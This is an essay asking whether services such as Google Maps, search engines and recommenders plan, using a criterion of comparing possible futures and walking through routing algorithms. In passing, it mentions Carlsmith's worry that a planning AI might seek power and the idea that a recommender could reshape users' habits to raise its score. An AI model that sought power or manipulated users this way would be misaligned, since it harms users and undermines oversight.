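# Whether search engines and mapping services such as Google Maps can be said to plan

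## What does it mean to ask whether Google Maps plans?

Google Maps gives directions from one place to another, search engines order web pages in answer to a query, and video sites such as YouTube suggest what to watch. Each picks one thing, or a short list of things, from an enormous number of possibilities. Researchers in artificial intelligence use the word "planning" for one way of doing that, in which a system works out a series of actions that would reach a goal. Many people would say that Google Maps does this. Others would say that software cannot plan a trip if it isn't going anywhere itself. The two groups may not disagree, because "Google Maps plans" can mean several things.

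Take one request for directions. In its documentation for developers, Google uses the example of a drive from 1800 Amphitheatre Parkway in Mountain View, California, to the corner of Sloat Boulevard and the Upper Great Highway in San Francisco. The request has to contain an origin, a destination, a mode of travel and a list of the details wanted in reply. What comes back is a route. Google's *Review the route response* explains that a route is the entire trip and that it consists of one or more legs. The legs in turn consist of steps, and each step, Google specifies, corresponds to a single navigation instruction. Someone who calls this planning could be making any of three claims:

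1. The service outputs a plan, meaning a description of steps that should lead from a present situation to a desired one.
2. The service plans, meaning that it arrives at its output by considering what the alternatives would lead to.
3. The service is a planning agent, meaning that it plans in order to choose its own actions or outputs in pursuit of an objective.

The list of turns from Mountain View to San Francisco is a plan in the sense just given, but that doesn't establish the other two claims, as a printed railway timetable shows. A passenger who has to be in Oxford by noon can read off a train, a change and an arrival time, so the timetable has supplied a plan. But the timetable did not compare that connection with a later one while the passenger was reading. If anybody planned, it was the railway's staff, months before. *Automated Planning and Acting* (Ghallab, Nau and Traverso) describes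 driverless trains and vending machines in much the same way. These machines run by themselves, but their designers did the deliberation (deciding which actions to take and how).

Suppose a driver has a ferry to catch. The coast road is quicker but sometimes floods, and the motorway is longer but reliable, so she takes the motorway. She has planned, and she did it in order to choose what to do. But she may never have produced a plan, if that means a description of steps, because she wrote nothing down and couldn't have recited the junctions. Now suppose she spends an evening with an atlas working out how she would drive to Samarkand, with no intention of going. She makes the same sort of comparison, but no journey depends on the result. When she drives to work the next morning by her usual route, half asleep, she has a purpose but does no planning.

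So outputting a plan is neither necessary nor sufficient for planning. A planning agent plans by definition, but evidence that a system plans does not show that it chooses its own actions. The word "planning" matters too, because "agent" alone can apply very broadly. The textbook section *Agents and Environments* uses it for anything that acts in an environment, including a worm, a corporation and a lamp.

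### The textbook sense and the everyday sense

Computer science has a standard account of planning. In their lecture slides *Planning*, Weld and Fox define it as the problem of finding a sequence of actions that leads from an initial situation to a goal, given descriptions of the situation, the goal and the possible actions. Russell and Norvig (2010), in *Artificial Intelligence*, add a fourth ingredient, a description of each action's result. The usual classroom example is a robot arm that has to restack toy blocks.

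The drive to San Francisco fits the account easily. The car starts at Amphitheatre Parkway. The actions available at any junction are to drive along one of the roads leading out, and each action takes the car to the next junction. The goal is for the car to be at Sloat Boulevard, and a solution is a sequence of road segments. The fit is imperfect because the textbook chapter *Deterministic Planning* assumes, among other things, that a single agent acts, that it can predict what its actions will do, and that nothing outside its control changes the world. Other people's cars violate the last assumption. But the chapter presents these assumptions as simplifications, and later chapters relax some of them, so traffic does not make planning impossible.

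In the textbook sense, then, finding a route is solving a planning problem. The definition requires only that a sequence be found, by any method, so a clerk who copies the right sequence out of a drawer also meets it. The epigraph of *Deterministic Planning*, a passage from the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the writer Dana Mackenzie, describes something more demanding. In it, a tribe plans a mammoth hunt by "imagining and comparing the consequences of several hunting strategies" with the help of a mental model of the world, which the clerk does not do. Under a similar test, the counterfactual-future criterion, a system counts as planning only if it represents the futures that different options would lead to and its output depends on comparing them.

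In everyday speech, planning also implies an intention to carry the plan out. Someone who says "I'm planning to drive up on Friday" means to go, whether or not they have looked at a map. The second edition of *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* opens its planning chapter with a line from Victor Hugo about the man who plans his day each morning "and follows out that plan". Google Maps does not plan in this sense. It has no intention of going to San Francisco, so it abandons nothing if the driver closes the app and stays at home.

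Google Maps has no intention of making the trip, but that alone doesn't show that it can't plan. A travel agent can plan a couple's honeymoon with no intention of going along. Researchers who build planning systems also often separate planning from execution inside a single machine. In the robot design that Ghallab and colleagues set out, the planning component only receives queries and returns plans, while an acting component turns the plans into commands, monitors what happens and reacts to events. A map service used by a driver resembles that design, with the driver as the acting component, and Ghallab and colleagues do mention machines whose human operator decides with the support of "advice and planning tools". The missing intention therefore seems to be a reason not to call Google Maps a planning agent, but not a reason to deny that it plans.

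However, Google Maps also does some of the work that Ghallab and colleagues assign to acting, which includes watching for trouble and revising the course. *Google Maps 101* (Lau, 2020) describes how the software automatically reroutes someone who is already driving when it predicts gridlock half an hour ahead.

### What goes in, what comes out, and when

Routing is the easiest of the three tasks to state exactly. The input, as Bast, Delling and colleagues (2015), in *Route Planning in Transportation Networks*, set it out, is a graph, a source and a target. The graph is a set of points with one-way links between them. For roads, the points are roughly junctions and the links stretches of road, and each link has a length that is zero or more. The length of a path is the sum of the lengths of its links:

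length(path) = ℓ(link 1) + ℓ(link 2) + … + ℓ(link n)

The output is the path from source to target for which this sum is smallest. "Length" can mean something other than distance. If each link carries a travel time in minutes, the shortest path is the fastest drive.

The user supplies only the two endpoints and perhaps some preferences. The rest comes from the service's model, which represents the roads and their traffic. According to Lau, Google combines live traffic data with a record of past patterns. Traffic on the 280 freeway in Northern California, for example, might typically move at 65 miles per hour between six and seven in the morning and at 15 to 20 in the late afternoon. Google explains that on long routes it uses real-time data to predict traffic on nearby segments and relies more on past patterns for distant ones. This is sensible because the driver won't reach the distant segments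 for an hour.

A search engine takes a query and returns an ordered list of pages from an index built before the query arrives. University of York's *AI search and recommendation algorithms* describes programs that crawl the web, an index built from what they collect, and a step that ranks the results. A recommender also returns a list, usually without a typed query, based on what the user has watched or bought before and the present context. Michael Schrage, interviewed in IEEE Spectrum's *Spotify, Machine Learning, and the Business of Recommendation Engines*, calls such systems predictors and notes that what a person will like, engage with and buy are different things to predict.

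Stray, Thorburn and Bengani (2023), in *What's the Difference Between Search and Recommendation?*, explain that search and recommendation systems both compute a score for each item from many signals and then sort the items by score. The two differ only in degree, according to how explicit the signals are. YouTube's search relies mostly on the words typed and its homepage mostly on past behaviour, while its "Up Next" list uses both past behaviour and the video now playing.

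The ten links on a page of search results are alternatives, ordered by which is likely to serve best, whereas a route is a series of steps towards a destination. So although Google Maps clearly outputs a plan, a search engine does not appear to. This leaves open whether a search engine plans, since the ferry passenger planned without handing anyone a list.

All of these systems do much of their work before a user makes a request. Query time is when the service answers a request. Training time is the earlier period in which computers worked out the tables and parameters that the answer relies on. In routing, this earlier work is usually called preprocessing. *Lower Bounds in the Preprocessing and Query Phases of Routing Algorithms* (2015) describes a stage that runs once, possibly for hours, after which users can make as many queries as they like.

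Preprocessing makes route queries much faster. *Parallel Contraction Hierarchies Can Be Efficient and Scalable* (2024) gives timings for a road network of North America with 87 million points. Dijkstra's algorithm, the classic method, uses no preprocessing and took 7.20 seconds per query on average. A program that spent 2,466 seconds preparing the network then answered queries in 79.1 microseconds, about 90,000 times faster. At those rates, the time saved exceeds the preparation time after about 340 queries, which a popular service would receive almost immediately.

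Preparation can go further still with compressed path databases, a method Bast and colleagues describe, which store for every point the first move of the shortest path to every other point. At query time, the program looks up the first move, goes to the next point, and repeats this until it arrives. Bast and colleagues consider the method inferior to others, and it can need a great deal of storage, but it is a real algorithm and uncomfortably similar to the railway timetable. Whether a service plans may therefore depend on when the question is asked. The service may have compared the alternatives last night and only be looking up the answer now, and it is not obvious whether that counts as planning.

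### Why usage does not settle it

People say that Google Maps planned their trip, but this doesn't settle whether it plans, because descriptions of the same feature differ on who does the planning. In November 2026 Google added itineraries to Ask Maps, the chat assistant in Google Maps that runs on its Gemini models. The summary of *New Ask Maps features to help with holiday travel and prep* (Khorasani, 2026) invites the reader to "plan holiday road trips", which makes the user the planner. *Google Maps expands Ask Maps with itineraries, list search, and appointment booking* (Steele, 2026) describes planning an itinerary "with" Ask Maps. A news outlet's headline for the same feature, *Google Maps Can Now Plan Your Entire Road Trip*, makes Google Maps the planner. Presumably none of the writers meant to take a position on whether Google Maps can plan.

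Even if everyone described Maps the same way, that would be weak evidence about whether it plans, because users see the route and not the process that produced it. A user would say "Maps planned my trip" whether the program had just compared thousands of routes or looked up the answer in a table.

Even if the directions are good, knowing whether a program plans helps us predict what it will do when conditions change. If a bridge closes, a program that compares routes through its model at query time will send drivers another way as soon as the closure is in the model, perhaps by a route it has never given before. A program that only reads stored answers will keep sending them to the bridge until somebody recomputes the table. Ghallab and colleagues make a similar point about robot vacuum cleaners and lawnmowers, which work well in the conditions they were designed for but may stop working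 properly on a steep slope or a slippery floor. Planning does not protect against a bad model, though. Lau reports that traffic fell by up to half worldwide when lockdowns started in early 2020, and that Google then changed its models to favour patterns from the previous two to four weeks. Before such a change, even a flawless comparison of routes would have relied on traffic patterns that no longer held.

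The risks a system poses also depend on whether it plans and what it plans about. In 2012, Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, used Google Maps as his example of software that plans routes well and has no reason to trick anyone (*Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*). This reassurance is plausible for a system that models roads and travel times, but it would be less so for a recommender that compared futures in which the user's habits differed, because changing the user would then be one way to get a better score.

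Whether a service plans also bears on who is responsible for a choice. The vending machine's designer did the deliberating, so a complaint about how it works goes to the designer or the firm. A driver who picks one of three displayed routes has made at least part of the decision herself. Her part shrinks when the service acts. Daniel (2026), in *Ask Maps gets more helpful with food ordering and more*, announces "agentic" food ordering, and International Business Times reports that Ask Maps can telephone local firms on a user's behalf to check for appointments. A similar argument reached the US Supreme Court in *Gonzalez v. Google*. Stray and colleagues recall that the plaintiffs argued that search engines differ from recommenders because they provide material only in response to users' requests. Several outside parties replied in their briefs that no clear line separates the two. Finding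 that the software plans would not make it liable for anything, but would help identify the choice that somebody has to answer for.

To test whether a system plans, we first need to know what comparing possible futures requires. Route finding is the most promising case. Ranking and recommending are harder to judge, and services built on language models, such as Ask Maps, are harder still because they write out plans in ordinary prose. We need to know which of these systems plan before it makes sense to ask whether planning makes any of them an agent, and whether the planner is the program, the service together with its users, or the company that runs it.

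## What does it take to plan by comparing possible futures?

The counterfactual-future criterion can be broken down into four conditions, all of which a system has to meet to count as planning:

1. The system represents several options.
2. It represents what each option would lead to.
3. It evaluates those possible futures.
4. Its output depends on the evaluation.

The driver with a ferry to catch met all four conditions. She had two roads in mind, and she pictured arriving on time by one and thought she might meet a flood on the other. She took the first because she cared more about being sure of catching the ferry than about having half an hour to spare.

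A driver choosing a route can fail to plan by comparing possible futures in several ways. If she knows of only one road, she has nothing to compare. If she picks whichever road has the lower number, she chooses without considering what would happen on either. She might also picture both journeys without judging which would be better. And if she compares them carefully but then just follows the car in front, the comparison makes no difference to where she goes.

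### Earlier versions of the idea

The name is only a convenient label, but the idea is decades old. John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, stated almost all of it in *Simple Deterministic Free Will* (2005). He splits whatever determines an action into two parts. One part computes the possible actions and their consequences, and the other decides which action is preferable and does it. For two actions, he writes the choice roughly like this:

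Choose(actor, a₁, a₂, s) = a₁ if Prefers(actor, Result(a₁, s), Result(a₂, s)), otherwise a₂

Here s is the present situation, and Result(a₁, s) is the situation that action a₁ would produce. Under a further formula, the actor does whatever Choose returns. McCarthy's example is "greedy John", who can do A₁ and have $2 million or do A₂ and have $1 million. John prefers any situation in which he is richer, so he does A₁. The example meets all four conditions, since it has two actions, a result for each, a preference between the results, and an action that follows from the preference.

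McCarthy adds that the results an actor computes are approximations rather than full states of the world, and he thinks part of the difficulty of building human-level AI is working out what sort of approximation to use. So a planner can picture the future in very little detail. The driver, for example, pictured little more than an arrival time and a flooded road.

He also considers a version in which the actor prefers one action to another directly, without comparing results. He doubts that this is a real generalisation, because he can't see how to represent ordinary preferences between actions except as preferences between their results. He may be right about people, but it is easy to write a program that scores each action and picks the highest-scoring one without representing any results. Such a program ranks its options, but it doesn't plan under the criterion, which requires representing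 possible futures.

McCarthy credits the AI researcher Gary Drescher with drawing a similar contrast in 1991, between laws that tie an action directly to a situation and what Drescher called the prediction-value paradigm. Drescher returned to the subject in *Good and Real* (2006), and the two kinds of system are now known as situation-action machines and choice machines. A passage that ArtsJournal quotes compares a situation-action machine to someone who keeps a list of rules in a wallet, looks up the one that fits, and obeys it without knowing why. A choice machine predicts the likely outcome of each action and chooses according to the value it assigns to each outcome.

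Psychologists use a similar definition. *Looking deeper into the algorithms underlying human planning* (Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues, 2026) defines planning as simulating the consequences of possible courses of action and selecting the one with the highest expected value. This is slightly stricter than the criterion, which lets a planner settle for a good enough option.

### Does a planner have to get better by planning?

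Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who was writing a report on whether power-seeking AI threatens humanity, debated a narrower question with one of the report's reviewers. Their exchange is in the comments on Carlsmith's *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2021). The reviewer is Ben Garfinkel. (Two of the reviewers were called Ben, but the commenter mentions an overall risk estimate of 0.4 percent, which was Garfinkel's.)

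Garfinkel's example is AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. AlphaGo combines a neural network, which takes in a position and suggests moves, with a procedure called Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many continuations and uses the results to evaluate the moves available now. Garfinkel thinks AlphaGo plans when the search is switched on. With the search off, the network produces whatever move its training has built in. It might still play as well as a person, but he doesn't think it would be planning.

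Another commenter objected that a large enough network might come to run simulations internally. Garfinkel granted that this was conceivable on a loose conception of planning, but he thought it would take a huge number of layers (the successive stages of calculation in a network), far more than eight.

Carlsmith responded by separating two senses of "planning". In the loose sense, which is his own, a system plans if something like simulation takes place and helps to determine the output "in the right way". In the strict sense, which he tentatively attributes to Garfinkel, the system's policy must also end up different and better because of the simulations. He offers a test to separate the two:

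1. Give the system an input, let it run its simulations, and record the output.
2. Give it the same input again.
3. Ask whether it could do better the second time because of the simulations it ran the first time.

A chess program could pass the stricter test if it saves its analysis and builds on it when the same position comes up again. If it did the same analysis but erased its memory after each move, it would plan only in the loose sense.

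This test probably does not capture what Garfinkel had in mind. He stressed that a chess player can find a better move by thinking for longer, and that AlphaGo with its search can do the same if it has more time. This improvement happens within a single decision, so a version of AlphaGo that discarded its search after every move would still show it, yet would fail the two-run test. The strict sense, as Carlsmith defines it, could therefore exclude Garfinkel's own example of a planner.

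The strict sense also has odd results for programs that give directions. Suppose a program compares all the relevant routes and finds the fastest. If someone asks again under the same conditions, it can't do better, but it would be strange to conclude that it hadn't planned. The criterion therefore requires only loose planning. Carlsmith agrees that strict planning brings extra dangers, since a system could change its behaviour without any new data. But he thinks loose planning is enough for the danger that most concerns him, which is that a system models the world, works out that gaining power would serve its goals, and acts on that.

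Carlsmith doesn't spell out what "in the right way" means, but some such phrase is necessary. A route finder's simulations might use up so much memory that it crashes and displays the last route it gave. Its output would have been different without the simulations, but it doesn't depend on how the simulated journeys turned out. The last of the four conditions mentions the evaluation in order to exclude such cases.

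### How much counterfactual thinking does planning need?

The philosopher Caterina Moruzzi asks for more than the criterion does. She is interested in recommendation systems and other software that filters what people see, and in how far people hand their own role as agents over to it. Moruzzi (2022), in *Climbing the Ladder*, argues that a system has to be able to reason counterfactually before we can attribute agency to it. She relies on Pearl and Mackenzie's "Ladder of Causation", which has three rungs:

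- **Correlation.** How probable is y, given that x is observed? This is written P(y | x).
- **Intervention.** How probable is y if I do x? This is written P(y | do(x)).
- **Counterfactuality.** Given that x and y actually happened, how probable is it that y′ would have happened if x′ had happened instead?

The first two questions can have different answers. Suppose the coast road floods one day in three and local drivers avoid it on those days. Every car recorded on it reached the ferry on time, so P(on time | coast road) is 1. But a visitor who took it whatever the weather would miss the ferry one day in three, so P(on time | do(coast road)) is about 2/3. Planning requires the second number, because the planner wants to know what would happen if it took the road. A system that used the first number to estimate this would still be planning, but with a bad model.

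Moruzzi thinks that an agent needs the top rung as well. Her example is Bob, who wants to lose weight. He notices that playing basketball goes along with weight loss, which is a correlation, and then joins a team to see whether it works, which is an intervention. He can't go back and not play, so he has to imagine whether he would have lost weight anyway. He can also judge whether cycling would help, although he has never tried it, by working out what it has in common with basketball. Moruzzi argues that agents need a model that extends beyond their experience, because they meet new situations and can't test every possibility.

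That is a good argument for having a model, but it doesn't show that a planner must reason about how the past might have gone. "Would I lose weight if I cycled?" is about an action Bob hasn't taken yet, and a planner with a good enough model of exercise could answer it at the level of intervention. Only the questions about Bob's past clearly need the top rung, such as whether he would have lost weight without basketball, or whether he would have gained it if he had eaten less on holiday in Italy. The driver can choose a road without knowing whether the other one would have got her to last Tuesday's ferry. Such reasoning could help her learn from a mistake, and it may be necessary for responsibility, which Moruzzi also mentions. Moruzzi's conclusion is about agency, so it could be right even if planning requires less.

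### Options that were never going to happen

"Counterfactual" may seem the wrong word for the criterion if planning doesn't require reasoning about how the past might have gone. A counterfactual is contrary to fact, but when the driver considers the motorway and the coast road, neither journey is contrary to fact yet, and she will make one of them.

Drescher's 2009 talk *Choice Machines, Causality, and Cooperation* explains the word "counterfactual" with a creature in a simulated world that has fruit on one side and a cliff on the other. The creature considers what would happen if it moved towards the cliff, and so it never does. Drescher describes the antecedent as "possibly contrary to fact". All but one of the options a planner compares will turn out to be contrary to fact, and the planner doesn't know which ones until it has finished. Even the future it predicts for the chosen option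 may never happen, for example if the motorway is closed. Replacing "counterfactual" with "hypothetical" would not change the four conditions.

A deterministic program always produces the same output from the same request and data. If only one output was ever possible, it is hard to see how the program had any options.

*Possibility and Could-ness* (Yudkowsky, 2008) describes a simple planning program. It starts from the present state and builds up a collection of states it has found a way to reach, labelling each one "reachable". If it has driving routes from San Jose to San Francisco and from San Francisco to Berkeley, it can label Berkeley reachable from San Jose before anyone sets off. Once it labels the goal reachable, it has a plan. Yudkowsky proposes that "could" refers to this label, so on this account "someone could get to Berkeley" means that a chain of actions leads there and that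 they would arrive if they chose to take those actions.

On this account, options are things the program represents, and physics need not leave them open. To choose, the program supposes that its output is A and works out what would follow, does the same for B, and returns whichever does better. Every step can be fully determined. Drescher's talk compares choice with addition, which a computer can do even though the total is fixed in advance.

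Some readers were unconvinced. Yudkowsky insisted in the comments that you can choose even if it's physically impossible for you to choose differently, and one reader replied that this was a matter of definition, not fact. The reader has a point about the word "choice", which people also use when deciding whom to blame. But the criterion doesn't depend on how we define the word or what we think about free will, because whether a program held two routes in memory and compared their travel times is a fact about the program.

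A program can read the right action from a table, so Yudkowsky overstates the case when he claims that nobody can write a decision algorithm that just outputs the only action it can output, without considering others. But it seems that somebody or something usually had to consider the alternatives to fill in the table.

A deeper problem arises when the program is part of the world it reasons about. *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* describes a deterministic decision procedure that will select exactly one action in a deterministic environment. It is unclear what would happen if the procedure selected another, since that would mean changing either the procedure or the rules it runs on. Drescher also says that he has no complete theory of this relation. A program can find a route without one, because it can use a map of roads and travel times to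 work out what follows from turning left or right, and the map need not contain the program.

### A reflex, a thermostat, a table and a chess program

An animal that blinks when a twig flies at its eye does better than one that doesn't, but the blink isn't planning because it follows directly from the stimulus. McCarthy contrasts it with deciding whether to go through some bushes by weighing the advantages against the risk to the eyes, which would be planning.

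An ordinary thermostat also fails. It turns the heating on when the temperature falls below a setting and off when the temperature rises above it. It has two possible outputs and tends to keep the room near the set temperature, but nothing in it represents how warm the room would be with the heating on or off. A more elaborate thermostat could pass if it predicted the temperature and the fuel bill under several heating schedules and then ran the cheapest one that kept the room warm.

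A program that plans and one that doesn't can play a game in the same way. McCarthy points out that the usual program for noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe) considers its choices, but the game has so few positions that another program could make the same moves by looking them up in a table. He concludes that a system's structure matters as well as its behaviour.

The contents of the table also matter. If the table lists a move for each position, the program that reads it makes no comparison. Another program might use a table that lists how each position will end with good play. It tries every legal move, looks up the ending each one leads to, and picks the move with the best ending. This program represents several futures and chooses by comparing them, although it calculated none of the endings itself. So a program that uses a lookup table may still be planning.

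A chess program that looks ahead clearly plans in this sense. It considers its own moves, the opponent's replies, its answers to those, and so on. The number of sequences grows quickly. K options at each of N steps give Kᴺ sequences, so 30 moves at each of four steps would give 810,000. Programs and people avoid examining most of them. Yudkowsky illustrates one way to do this with a puzzle in which a player has to cover any one of three boards with dominoes. Each domino covers one grey square and one yellow square, so a board with unequal numbers of the two colours can't be covered. This rules out two of the boards before the player places any dominoes. A planner therefore doesn't have to examine every option one at a time.

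### Is the criterion too broad or too narrow?

The criterion is less broad than it may seem, because it excludes some of the many programs that make predictions and pick the largest. For example, a program might predict tomorrow's temperature in ten cities and print the name of the hottest. It has ten possible outputs and ten predictions, but the predictions are not about what its outputs would lead to, since the temperatures will be the same whichever name it prints.

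Other cases are harder to exclude. A lift controller might predict how long a passenger would wait for each of three lifts, then send the one that would arrive first. It meets all four conditions, though many people would find it generous to say that it plans. But excluding it would mean setting a minimum number of steps that a planner must look ahead, and any number would be arbitrary. McCarthy faces the same problem and accepts that the simplest case needs only one branching point, as in the greedy John example. It seems better to say that the lift controller plans one step ahead and that a chess program plans many more. Saying that a system plans is then a modest claim, and it is more interesting to ask what the system predicts and how far ahead.

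The hardest borderline cases involve stored values. Psychologists distinguish model-based control, which simulates what actions would lead to, from model-free control, which relies on values stored from how similar actions turned out before. Kuperwajs and colleagues describe an experiment, the two-step task, that tries to separate them. Each first choice usually leads to a particular second stage, where another choice may earn money. Suppose the left button usually leads to the blue stage but this time leads to the green one, which pays. A purely model-free learner would tend to press left again, because left was followed by a reward. A model-based learner would press right, because right usually leads to the green stage. The original study found that people use a mixture, although later researchers have argued that model-free processes can produce the model-based pattern, and vice versa.

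An action's stored value summarises its past results. If that value isn't connected to a representation of what the action would lead to now, a system that picks the action with the highest value is closer to a situation-action machine than to a planner. If the reward moves, such a system has to learn again by trial and error, while a model-based system can adjust once its model includes the new location.

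By this criterion, whether a system plans depends on how it arrives at its output, not on how good the output is, so an expert may plan less than a beginner. A learner driver who works out each turn plans, while someone who has driven the route for twenty years does not, although she drives it better. Similarly, a chess master may see the right move at once. McCarthy notes that practice often serves to replace the comparison of consequences with an automatic response, because comparing is too slow.

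People also combine planning with habit. In what Kuperwajs and colleagues call the plan-until-habit scheme, a person searches forward for some number of steps and then uses habitual values to judge the positions reached. Someone driving across the country might carefully compare motorways but drive the last two miles by habit. Planning can also happen at a different time from the choice. The review reports that the simulation that supports planning sometimes happens when a reward arrives or during rest between trials. Anyone who claims that a person or a program plans should therefore say which part of the task the planning covers and when the comparison takes place.

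### Changing a prediction to see whether the output changes

Behaviour gives only indirect evidence of planning, but a well-designed experiment can strengthen that evidence. McCarthy proposes one in which an ape pushes a lever left or right to knock a prize off a shelf. The prize then bounces off six baffles and ends up with either the ape or a rival. Each baffle can be set in two ways, which gives 64 combinations. If an ape trained on 32 of them could handle the other 32 without further trial and error, McCarthy thinks it would be reasonable to conclude that the ape predicts the bounces. Such a result would rule out simple memorising, though not quite a shortcut such as a rule based on how many baffles point left.

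With software we can often do better, because we can change the program's predictions directly. Suppose a route finder has two candidates, a motorway route with a predicted time of 52 minutes and a coastal one with a predicted time of 58, and it returns the motorway. We change only the motorway's predicted time inside the program, then let the program finish. If it compares predicted times, it should still return the motorway at 55 minutes but switch to the coast road at 60. If we then raise the coast road's time to 65, it should switch back.

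If a program chose the motorway by some other method and added the 52-minute prediction afterwards for display, it would still return the motorway however we changed that number. A table that lists only the recommended route contains no prediction to change. Changing its entry would give a different route, but only because the entry is the answer itself.

We also learn more by altering the program's prediction than by altering its input. If we report that a bridge has closed and the route changes, the program may have compared journeys or followed a stored rule for that closure. Altering the prediction differs from the test in Kenton and colleagues' causal definition of agents, which is whether a system would have behaved differently if its actions had affected the world differently.

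The test can show that the output depends on some internal quantity, but not that the quantity stands for what an option would lead to. Changing a quantity that is just a score would change the output too. If the output doesn't change, the program may still be using a second copy of the prediction that we missed. Finding any prediction to change may be hard in a neural network, though researchers have tried with language models. It is much easier in a conventional route finder, because the programmers decided where to store the travel times.

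## Does finding a route involve comparing possible futures?

A road network of four junctions is small enough to follow a route finder by hand. A driver is at S and wants to reach T. She can go through A or through B, and the roads take these times:

- S to A: 4 minutes
- A to T: 6 minutes
- S to B: 5 minutes
- B to T: 3 minutes

The journey takes 10 minutes through A and 8 through B. The road to A is the quicker road out of S, so a program that always took the quickest next road would choose the slower route. To find the faster route, a program has to take account of what comes after the first junction.

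### Two ways to search the same map

Dijkstra's algorithm records the shortest time it has found so far for reaching each junction. It repeatedly picks the junction with the lowest recorded time among those it hasn't dealt with yet, and checks where the roads out of that junction lead. On this map it goes as follows:

1. It starts at S and records 4 minutes for A and 5 for B.
2. It picks A, follows the road to T, and records 10 minutes for T.
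3. It picks B and finds that T is 8 minutes away by that route, so it replaces the 10 with an 8.
4. It picks T, stops, and returns S-B-T.

The program can safely stop when it picks T. On a larger map, other junctions might still be unpicked, but they would all be at least 8 minutes from S. Since no road takes less than zero minutes, a route through them couldn't reach T in under 8 minutes.

Dijkstra's algorithm finds the fastest route without listing every route. In a square grid of streets, ten blocks by ten, 184,756 routes lead from the south-west corner to the north-east if you go only north and east, but the grid has just 121 junctions. Suppose the program finds two ways to reach one of those junctions, one taking nine minutes and the other twelve. Any onward journey would take three minutes longer with the slower start, so the program can discard all the routes that begin that way in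 one step.

A* (pronounced "A star") works in the same way but adds an estimate of the time remaining. As Bast and colleagues explain, the estimate has to be a lower bound, meaning that it never exceeds the true time. Suppose the estimates are 5 minutes at A, 3 at B and 0 at T. A* then picks the junction with the lowest sum of time so far and estimated time remaining:

1. From S, it gives A a total of 4 + 5 = 9 and B a total of 5 + 3 = 8.
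2. It picks B, follows the road to T, and gives T a total of 8 + 0 = 8.
3. It picks T, because 8 is less than 9, and returns S-B-T.

A* has found the same route without examining the road from A to T. If the road from B to T took 7 minutes instead of 3, A* would still pick B first, but it would then find a 12-minute route to T. A's total of 9 would now be the lowest, so A* would follow the road from A, find a 10-minute route, and return S-A-T.

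### Does ruling out a route count as considering it?

Dijkstra's algorithm calculated how long both journeys would take. A* did not calculate this for the journey through A, so one might object that it represented only one future and had no other to compare it with.

But the 9 that A* computed for A is a prediction that that journey would take at least nine minutes. The program had found a journey of eight minutes, so it didn't need a more exact figure. Someone who has to be in Oxford by noon can rule out a bus that leaves at half past eleven and takes at least an hour, even if she doesn't know exactly when it arrives. It would be odd to say that she never considered what would happen if she caught it.

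The estimates also affect the output. If we raise the estimate at B from 3 to 7 without changing the roads, B's total becomes 12. A* then goes through A first, reaches T with a total of 10, and returns S-A-T. That route is a mistake, caused by an estimate that now exceeds the true time from B, but it shows that the answer depends on what the program predicts about each option.

This counts as considering a future only if the estimate is about the journey, which a random number would not be. Bast and colleagues describe two ways to get estimates. One is to divide the straight-line distance by the highest speed on the network, which is simple but usually gives a bound too low to help much. A better method stores travel times between every junction and a few landmarks. If the fastest drive to a landmark takes 30 minutes from A and 25 minutes from T, then A must be at least 5 minutes from T.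 Otherwise a driver could get from A to the landmark through T in less than 30 minutes.

Other shortcuts do leave options out. Some programs search only major roads once they are far from both ends of the trip. Bast and colleagues call this a popular heuristic but note that it may miss the shortest path. Such a program doesn't represent, even roughly, what would happen on a minor road in the middle of the trip. It can still plan, but only among the remaining routes.

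### What is left to compare after preprocessing?

A program that uses contraction hierarchies does much of the comparing before anyone asks for a route. It removes junctions from the map one at a time, starting with the least important. Each time, it checks whether the quickest way between two of the junction's neighbours ran through that junction. If so, and if no other way is equally quick, the program adds a shortcut between those neighbours that takes the same time.

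On the four-junction map, suppose the program removes A first. The quickest way from S to T goes through B, so the program adds no shortcut. When it removes B, it adds a shortcut from S to T of 8 minutes and stores a note that the shortcut passes through B. A driver who later asks for a route gets S-B-T from this shortcut, and the program has no alternatives left to compare because it already compared the routes through A and B when it removed A.

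On a real network, the program still compares whole journeys, although it worked out parts of them earlier. It searches forwards from the start and backwards from the destination, and in both searches it follows only roads and shortcuts that lead to more important junctions. The two searches can meet at several junctions. For each of these, the program adds the travel time from the start and the travel time to the destination, then chooses the junction with the smallest total.

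With hub labels, every junction has a stored list of travel times to certain other junctions, called its hubs. For a trip from S to T, the program finds the hubs on both junctions' lists and chooses the one that gives the shortest total travel time. Bast and colleagues reported in 2015 that this was the fastest known method for road networks, and that a query took about as long as five accesses to the computer's main memory.

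The limit of this approach is a table with an entry for every pair of junctions. For the North American network of 87 million points, that would be about 7.6 quadrillion entries, so nobody is likely to store it in full. As in noughts and crosses, a program with a table of outcomes still has something to compare. If the entries are travel times, a program finding a route from S to T can look up 6 minutes from A to T and 3 from B to T. It adds the 4 and 5 minutes needed to reach A and B, and compares 10 with 8. If the entry for S and T is only the instruction "go to B", the program follows it without comparing anything.

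### Did the planning happen earlier, or not at all?

A table of first moves can work like a railway timetable, which the staff planned long before the passenger read it. If a program filled the table by comparing routes, that program did the planning at training time, and the program that reads the table at query time does none. The service as a whole plans only if we count the first program as part of it. That seems reasonable if the program runs regularly to keep the table up to date. If the company deleted the program and kept only the table, the service would no longer plan, though it would still give out the results of earlier planning.

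Suppose a company instead builds its table by recording which way most taxi drivers turn at each junction for each destination. The entries might all be identical to the ones a route finder would compute, but this company's software has never compared two journeys, and the taxi drivers did any planning. Under the counterfactual-future criterion, then, two services can give identical answers from identical tables even though only one of them plans. The difference would show when a new road opened. A company with a route finder could recompute its table at once, while the company relying on taxi drivers would have to wait for them to find the road.

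Stored shortcuts go out of date, as the table does when a bridge closes. If the road from B to T slows from 3 minutes to 7 after preprocessing, drivers who follow the 8-minute shortcut will take 12 minutes when another route would take 10. Landmark estimates remain valid after a slowdown, because a lower bound on the old travel time is also a lower bound on a longer one.

Engineers have therefore looked for ways to update the stored results quickly. Bast and colleagues describe Customizable Route Planning, which splits preprocessing into two phases. The first depends only on how the roads connect, so it rarely needs repeating. The second adds current travel times and is quick enough to repeat when traffic changes. They report that some algorithms can take in current traffic in under a second on an ordinary server. *Optimized Customizable Route Planning in Large Road Networks with Batch Processing*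 (2026) continues research on the approach. When a service recomputes its stored results every few seconds, it matters much less whether the comparison happened just before or just after the driver's request.

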